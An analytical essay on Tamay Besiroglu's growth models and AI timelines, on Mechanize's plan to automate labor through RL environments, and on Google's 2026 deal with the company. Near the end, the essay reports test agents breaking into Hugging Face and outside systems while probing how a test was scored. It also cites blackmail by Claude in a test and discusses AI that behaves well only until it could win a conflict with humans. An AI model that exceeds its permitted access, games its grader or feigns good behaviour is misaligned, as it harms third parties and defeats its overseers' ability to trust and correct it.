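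Clancy's second, less theoretical argument was that he expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, some trades have no written data to learn from, drugs need trials, many professions need licenses, and audiences like live performers. Each of these would slow only some industries. But when AI makes an industry very productive, its output tends to become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, so overall growth comes to depend mostly on the slow industries. In politics and advertising, extra intelligence may cancel out because rivals use it against each other.

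On experiments, Besiroglu replied that a rich economy could launch tens or hundreds of rockets at once instead of one a year, and could replace some tests with simulations. Clancy rightly found this speculative. Parallel tests can't replace a sequence in which each design depends on what the last failure showed.

The two men agreed on most of the economics. They disagreed about whether AI will take over a broad range of work at once or do so piecemeal. A growth model cannot settle that, because the modeler has to assume the answer. At the end of the debate, Besiroglu called any estimate from 25% to 75% reasonable.

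### What GATE adds

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation of how AI investment, automation and economic growth affect one another, and anyone can run it online. Erdil initiated the project and Besiroglu coordinated it. The 2023 review mostly took capable AI as given, whereas in GATE, spending on chips and research increases the compute available for AI, more compute lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more compute. The model assumes a planner who knows how automation will unfold and chooses how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

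According to its announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) projects that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. It also projects that the world will accumulate enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades, and that economic growth during automation will be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. Epoch warned readers not to treat these figures as precise predictions.

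*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) examined how much the model's results depend on its assumptions. With the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then made the model more pessimistic in three ways: developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubted that full automation was possible, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

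That robustness offers limited reassurance because the default model already fails in the near term. It gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely, and optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025. They suggested that the world may be investing too little, but said they could not explain most of the gap between the model and reality.

GATE leaves out shortages of training data and any separate cost for robots, both of which would slow automation. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would speed up growth. The strength of its bottlenecks is based on studies of how easily the US economy substitutes capital for labor, but tasks in an automated economy may depend on each other quite differently.

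The economist Ben Golub, in a largely admiring review that Epoch AI published, objected that this number stays fixed throughout the simulation. AI that begins by helping experienced staff may later manage or replace them, and Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if that happened.

### When full automation might arrive

Barnett and Besiroglu's *The Direct Approach* (2023) used scaling laws to estimate how much training compute full automation might need. The idea is that if a model can write long technical documents that nobody can distinguish from an expert's, it can probably do much of the expert's work.

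In the Chinchilla formula, a model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.16, so the judge would need about 30 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. With a tenth of that excess loss, the judge would need about 300 tokens. Extending the curve to the length of a scientific paper gives a compute requirement, which Barnett and Besiroglu treated as an upper bound because developers may find ways to teach the same skills with less compute. The main weakness is the inference from writing about work to doing it, since a convincing report of an experiment does not show that the model could have run it.

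In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely that AI would match human abilities this century, and expected automation to be concentrated around mid-century. In April 2025 he and Erdil discussed AI timelines on the Dwarkesh Podcast with its host, Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize. The description of the episode, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), gives "2045+ timelines" for the two men together, so 2045 can't be taken as Besiroglu's own estimate. They expected explosive growth eventually, with the economy doubling every year or two.

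They expected such a late date mainly because compute can't keep growing at its recent pace. GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 FLOP, adjusted for better methods, and the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and better methods kept halving the requirement every 8.4 months, developers would close that gap in about ten years. But Erdil and Besiroglu thought compute might grow only another thousandfold before its growth slowed, and developers would then close most of the gap much more slowly. The requirement is also little more than a guess, with a plausible range in GATE from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

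### Why Besiroglu doubts a software-only explosion

A faster path would be a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate without needing much more hardware. Besiroglu has studied the underlying question since his thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, which applied idea production functions to machine learning. He later wrote *The Economic Impacts of AI Augmented R&D* with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, and cited it to Clancy to argue that research inputs can grow much faster when they consist of compute rather than people. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, supplied GATE's software figures. Its best data came from the chess program Stockfish, where doubling human effort sped up progress by about a third. Across several kinds of software, r was about 1.25, far above the 0.32 for the whole US economy.

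That figure seems to favor an explosion only if research depends little on experiments. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. But researchers also need to run experiments, which use the same chips. Suppose research combines thinking and experiments the way the earlier production function combines labor and capital. If experiments have a weight of 20%, the effective value of r is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. With any higher weight, it falls below 1 and progress slows down. None of these estimates is precise enough to rule out either acceleration or a slowdown.

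On the podcast, Besiroglu doubted the explosion because of diminishing returns, the need for experiments and the large concentrations of hardware they require. He accepted that an explosion would be quite likely if AI matched people as early as 2027, because that would mean human-level ability had not needed much compute. His doubts therefore depend partly on his long timelines. The MIT FutureTech finding that many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale supports these doubts, since software progress would then need more hardware too.

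He also expects less from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" than from AI that does ordinary work throughout the economy. One reason comes from the growth models, in which a thousandfold increase in research, with r at 0.32, would eventually make the economy about nine times as productive as it would otherwise have been. That gain is huge, but AI that replaces labor everywhere lets investment multiply the workforce, with no comparable ceiling in the model. Erdil and Besiroglu also argued on the podcast that inventions need supply chains, capital and learning by doing before they change much.

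One written response to the podcast rejected this view entirely. It argued that good reasoning is scarce almost everywhere, which is why societies spend so much on education, and that better reasoning would help remove the other bottlenecks. It added that AI can speed up research without having every skill of a human researcher, since people can fill in the gaps. It also said it seemed odd to spend an hour explaining why AI would not be very effective and then predict growth of 30% a year.

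The last complaint can be answered, because the two claims concern different decades. The other two complaints are stronger. Besiroglu had told Clancy that extra cognitive effort would find ways around slow experiments, and the same reasoning should apply inside an AI company.

### Evidence from 2026

In 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu said that AI was much worse at deciding which problems to pursue than at solving them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a similar claim in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts, and the models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months. This directly weakens the experiment bottleneck, because a researcher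 who learns more from each run needs fewer chips.

Inventing a new method proved harder. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could match a recent human-developed training method that they had not been exposed to. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

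Evidence from inside a leading company is mixed. Google DeepMind, where Besiroglu reportedly now works, said in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, while the later remark came from an interview, but the pace of progress could have changed in the weeks after the report.

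The wider economy shows little acceleration so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". These figures count against GATE's default path for the 2020s. They are much less relevant to the 2023 review, whose predictions begin only when AI can do most of the work in the economy. Both Clancy and Besiroglu would expect figures like these before then.

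## Mechanize's plan to automate all labor and the objections to it

In April 2025 Besiroglu moved from studying automation to trying to bring it about, founding Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had worked with him at Epoch on growth and scaling. In their launch statement, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they aimed to enable the full automation of the economy, which they thought would probably cause explosive growth. They bet that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs rather than from creating AI geniuses.

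Mechanize measured its market by wages, which total about $18 trillion a year for American workers and about $60 trillion for workers worldwide. The larger figure shows how much work there is to automate, but AI companies could not expect to collect anything close to it. If several of them sold automated labor, competition would push its price toward the cost of running the computers, and most of the savings would go to customers.

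Mechanize's first backers included Nat Friedman, a former head of the code-hosting site GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Google's Jeff Dean also invested, according to WizCase's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles*, which relayed an interview with the founders in The New York Times.

### What the company sells

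Mechanize builds reinforcement learning (RL) environments and sells them to leading AI labs, which use them to train their own models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The environment supplies the task, a simulated workplace and the grader. A model might have to add a feature to an application, reorganize a codebase or find a bug.

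At the launch, the founders said they hoped such training would fix models' unreliability, poor handling of long contexts and inability to carry out long plans. They wanted environments with interruptions, coworkers and goals that lack clear criteria for success. They started with software engineering, where grading is easier because a computer can run a program and check what it does. Most jobs cannot be checked this way, so success in software would leave much of the plan untested. WizCase reported that the founders thought full automation could take 10 to 30 years.

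### Replication training

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, published two months after the launch, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compared RL to language models before GPT-3. Developers had tuned those models separately for each task, but GPT-3 trained on so much varied text that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. RL in 2025 still relied on a small number of narrow environments, and the resulting skills transferred poorly. The founders expected training on thousands of varied environments to solve this.

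They estimated how much material this would take from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. They assumed that a person would need five minutes for each:

600,000 × 5 minutes = 3 million minutes = 50,000 hours ≈ 5.7 years

The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The founders considered 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 times as much, comparable to a leading lab's budget for pretraining (the initial training on text). If task time increases by the same factor, training at that scale would require about 6,000 years of tasks. The founders rounded this to 10,000 years and claimed only that the order of magnitude was likely to be right.

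The calculation assumes that developers keep R1's numbers of attempts per problem and passes through the data. If a model made ten times as many attempts at each task, 600 years of tasks would use up the same compute. The 6,000 years in the calculation are also years of work around the clock, equal to about 26,000 years of ordinary employment at 2,000 hours a year. The founders compared their total with large projects such as Windows Server 2008, which took an estimated 10,000 years of human effort. If that estimate counts working years, the training would need two or three projects of that size.

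No company could write that many tasks by hand, so the founders proposed replication training, in which models reproduce existing software. Each task includes a detailed specification and a working reference program. The model writes its own version, and the grader tests whether the two programs behave identically. To copy a 10,000-line tool that encrypts and decrypts files, for example, a model has to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own mistakes and keep working when a result merely looks good enough. The internet has a vast supply of software to copy, just as it had the text used to train GPT-3.

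Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that good tests take substantial engineering work and that engineers seldom need an exact copy of a program, except when they move software to a new language or replace an old system. The founders also doubted that replication training would lead to full automation. They thought it might produce models that build complex software from a precise design but still manage and plan poorly outside programming.

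In May 2026 Mechanize released GBA Eval, a test of how well models handle a long software project. An AI agent has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). Such an emulator is a program that imitates the handheld game console closely enough to run its games. Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models can program. A day-long project is more realistic than a short exercise, but the test covers only one project, and a model may have seen published emulators for this console in training.

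### Two kinds of backlash

Many people objected to the company because they feared for their livelihoods, and Barnett had given them reason to. In an article from earlier in 2025, quoted in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, he put the chance that human wages would crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. He reasoned that companies may be able to add AI workers much faster than factories, land or energy. Each additional worker would then produce less, and pay would fall toward the cost of running an AI, which may be less than a person needs to survive.

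The founders answered that people have sources of income besides wages and could live on "rents, dividends, and government welfare", according to HackSignal's *AI Startup Mechanize Sparks Controversy with Vision of Full Work Automation*. In a later post, which Drago also quotes, Mechanize argued that rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale even though the wealthy have every reason to prevent it. It concluded that most people would share in the gains and live far better than today.

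Drago replied that governments invest in their citizens partly because they depend on them. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and many treat them badly. Mechanize had cited Qatar as a success, but Drago considers it an exception. Barnett had also warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, a caveat the later post left out.

Retired people can live securely without a wage, but workers' taxes pay for much of their support, so today's welfare states are weak evidence about a world in which almost nobody's work has economic value. Mechanize's optimism depends on ordinary people keeping political power or property after they lose their bargaining power as workers.

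People who worry about AI risk objected that donors had supported Epoch partly to help society prepare for advanced AI, and three of its staff were now using their expertise to speed it up. The FrontierMath dispute had already damaged trust in Epoch. Some critics asked whether Epoch should return money to donors, and whether Mechanize would pay for any benchmarks developed at Epoch. One critic suspected that donors had in effect funded early work on Mechanize through the founders' salaries, but conceded there was no proof that the founders had begun it while at Epoch.

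Defenders pointed out that Epoch had set out to understand AI and had never promised to slow it down. The founders had also voiced doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk long before they left. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had grown more skeptical of the risk, but that his staff held a range of views and people on all sides used Epoch's data. This is a good answer to the charge of betrayal, but it leaves open whether speeding up automation is wise, which the founders discussed in two essays that autumn.

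### Is full automation inevitable?

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. In their view, a company can only speed up full automation or wait for others to achieve it.

Mechanize's founders began with inventions that several people made independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same method of smelting aluminum on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders also argued that isolated societies converge. When the Spanish reached the Aztec Empire in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both societies had irrigation, currency, cities laid out on grids, tax bureaucracies and professional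 armies.

Next they considered attempts to stop a technology. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and efforts to limit their spread did not stop countries from building them. US controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The founders argued that human cloning, an apparent counterexample, shows little after a single generation of restraint, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

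Mechanize's founders argued that AI quickly offers a large advantage. In their example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argued that countries that kept people in every job would fall behind, and that AI that replaces workers would eventually win out. They also considered this outcome desirable because it could bring medical cures, longer lives and an end to chronic pain.

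Drago disputed the founders' history. They list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations arrived at independently, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a complex astronomical calculator, and nothing equal to it appeared again for more than a thousand years. Drago also noted that the founders start with a claim about technology in general and later limit it to technologies that offer a decisive advantage. If they judge whether an advantage was decisive by whether people adopted the technology, no example could disprove their claim.

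Independent discoveries show that one inventor's refusal rarely matters. They show less about whether governments acting together could prevent an invention, since nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The examples also include only technologies that someone invented, because those that nobody pursued leave few traces.

Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidized it long before it could compete, and it now matches fossil fuels on cost. The founders could answer that this fits their rule, because energy has substitutes. The question is then whether AI that assists people can substitute well enough for AI that replaces them. Drago proposes personal AI systems that draw on one individual's knowledge, and narrow scientific tools in place of general-purpose agents. Products for individuals might also improve faster because they have more customers. Drago,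 who co-founded a company that builds personal AI, admits that these ideas are speculative. The founders have the stronger argument about the long run, because a system that needs a person for every task can't expand as fast as one that doesn't.

Mechanize has a weaker case for acting now. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who agrees that technology largely shapes society, compares the end of British rule in Canada and India. Independence was probably inevitable for both, but Canada got it slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Similarly, a slower transition to advanced AI would give societies more time to pass laws and prepare for cyberattacks and engineered plagues. The writer accepts that delay also causes deaths, for example by holding back self-driving cars.

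Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology. The timing of full automation is therefore a choice, and inevitability can't justify speeding it up. The case for doing so has to rest on the claim that full automation will turn out well, which they discuss in two short paragraphs of a long essay.

### Trial and error or one critical attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that advanced AI will kill everyone. They argue that current training methods would give a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, goals that nobody intended, and that it would destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book offers parables instead of evidence.

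Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answered that evolution acts only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure for AI, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They considered gradient descent closer to a child learning the values of the surrounding culture, which are fairly predictable.

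They also discussed the book's examples of bad behavior, including blackmail by Claude in a test and antisemitic posts by xAI's chatbot Grok. They wrote that such behavior is rare and resembles human vices more than alien drives. They argued that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and hardly anyone finds it planning to kill people. They compared insisting that a friendly model may be hiding its real motives to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

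S.K., a commenter on LessWrong, replied that no current model could take over, so a model with hostile goals would have nothing to gain by trying. Human-like motives are not very reassuring either, since people have committed genocide. Other critics noted that many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training, however finely training adjusts the parameters. Training does differ from evolution in giving developers direct control over the network, but that control does not guarantee that the model will have the goals they intended.

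The central disagreement is about whether developers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, and that those ideas must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between these two kinds of AI. They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, since nobody can easily shut it down but it can't conquer the world. They argue that AI will pass through similar stages and that developers will be able to find and fix problems along the way, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

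Critics reply that gradual progress still leads to a first system that could win a conflict with humans. They argue that success with weaker models does not show how that system will behave, because an AI that behaves well only while it would lose looks the same in tests as a trustworthy one. Trial and error works when people can notice failures and survive them, and they might not be able to do either with the next failure.

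The founders are right that a theory with no testable predictions about existing systems deserves less confidence. But as a commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued, some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of early evidence can't rule them out. The founders' optimism also assumes that results from weaker models will hold for much stronger ones.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Training had not kept these capable agents within bounds, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares. The break-ins also support the founders, because the agents were pursuing their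 tasks recklessly rather than plotting against humanity, and the companies could investigate and respond.

### Google's deal

Business Insider first reported Google's talks with Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, on August 5, 2026. Four people familiar with the talks said the deal would be worth more than $1.5 billion, though the terms could still change, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. One of them said Google would hire some of the staff and receive a nonexclusive license, so Mechanize could still sell the same technology to others (鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026)). Both companies declined to comment.

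Under the deal, Mechanize would have kept its technology and continued as a company, 智东西 reported. Mechanize had raised $9.1 million in April at a valuation of $500 million. The reported price was three times that valuation, or about $43 million per employee. Google had used similar deals to hire staff from the startups Windsurf and Character AI. Such deals can let a buyer avoid the antitrust review that a full acquisition would bring.

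IT之家 reported in September that Google DeepMind had finished hiring Besiroglu and more than ten Mechanize engineers. The new hires work mainly on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expected to continue its other business without its founding team. IT之家 did not give a final price or confirm the terms of the license.

Google's models had fallen behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's at programming, and Mechanize specialized in training models to program. The offer therefore supports the founders' judgment that leading labs need better RL environments, though it is no evidence that the same approach will automate other jobs. It is also in some tension with their essay on inevitability. Full automation may be inevitable, but Google was apparently willing to pay $1.5 billion because a few dozen people could help it catch up sooner.
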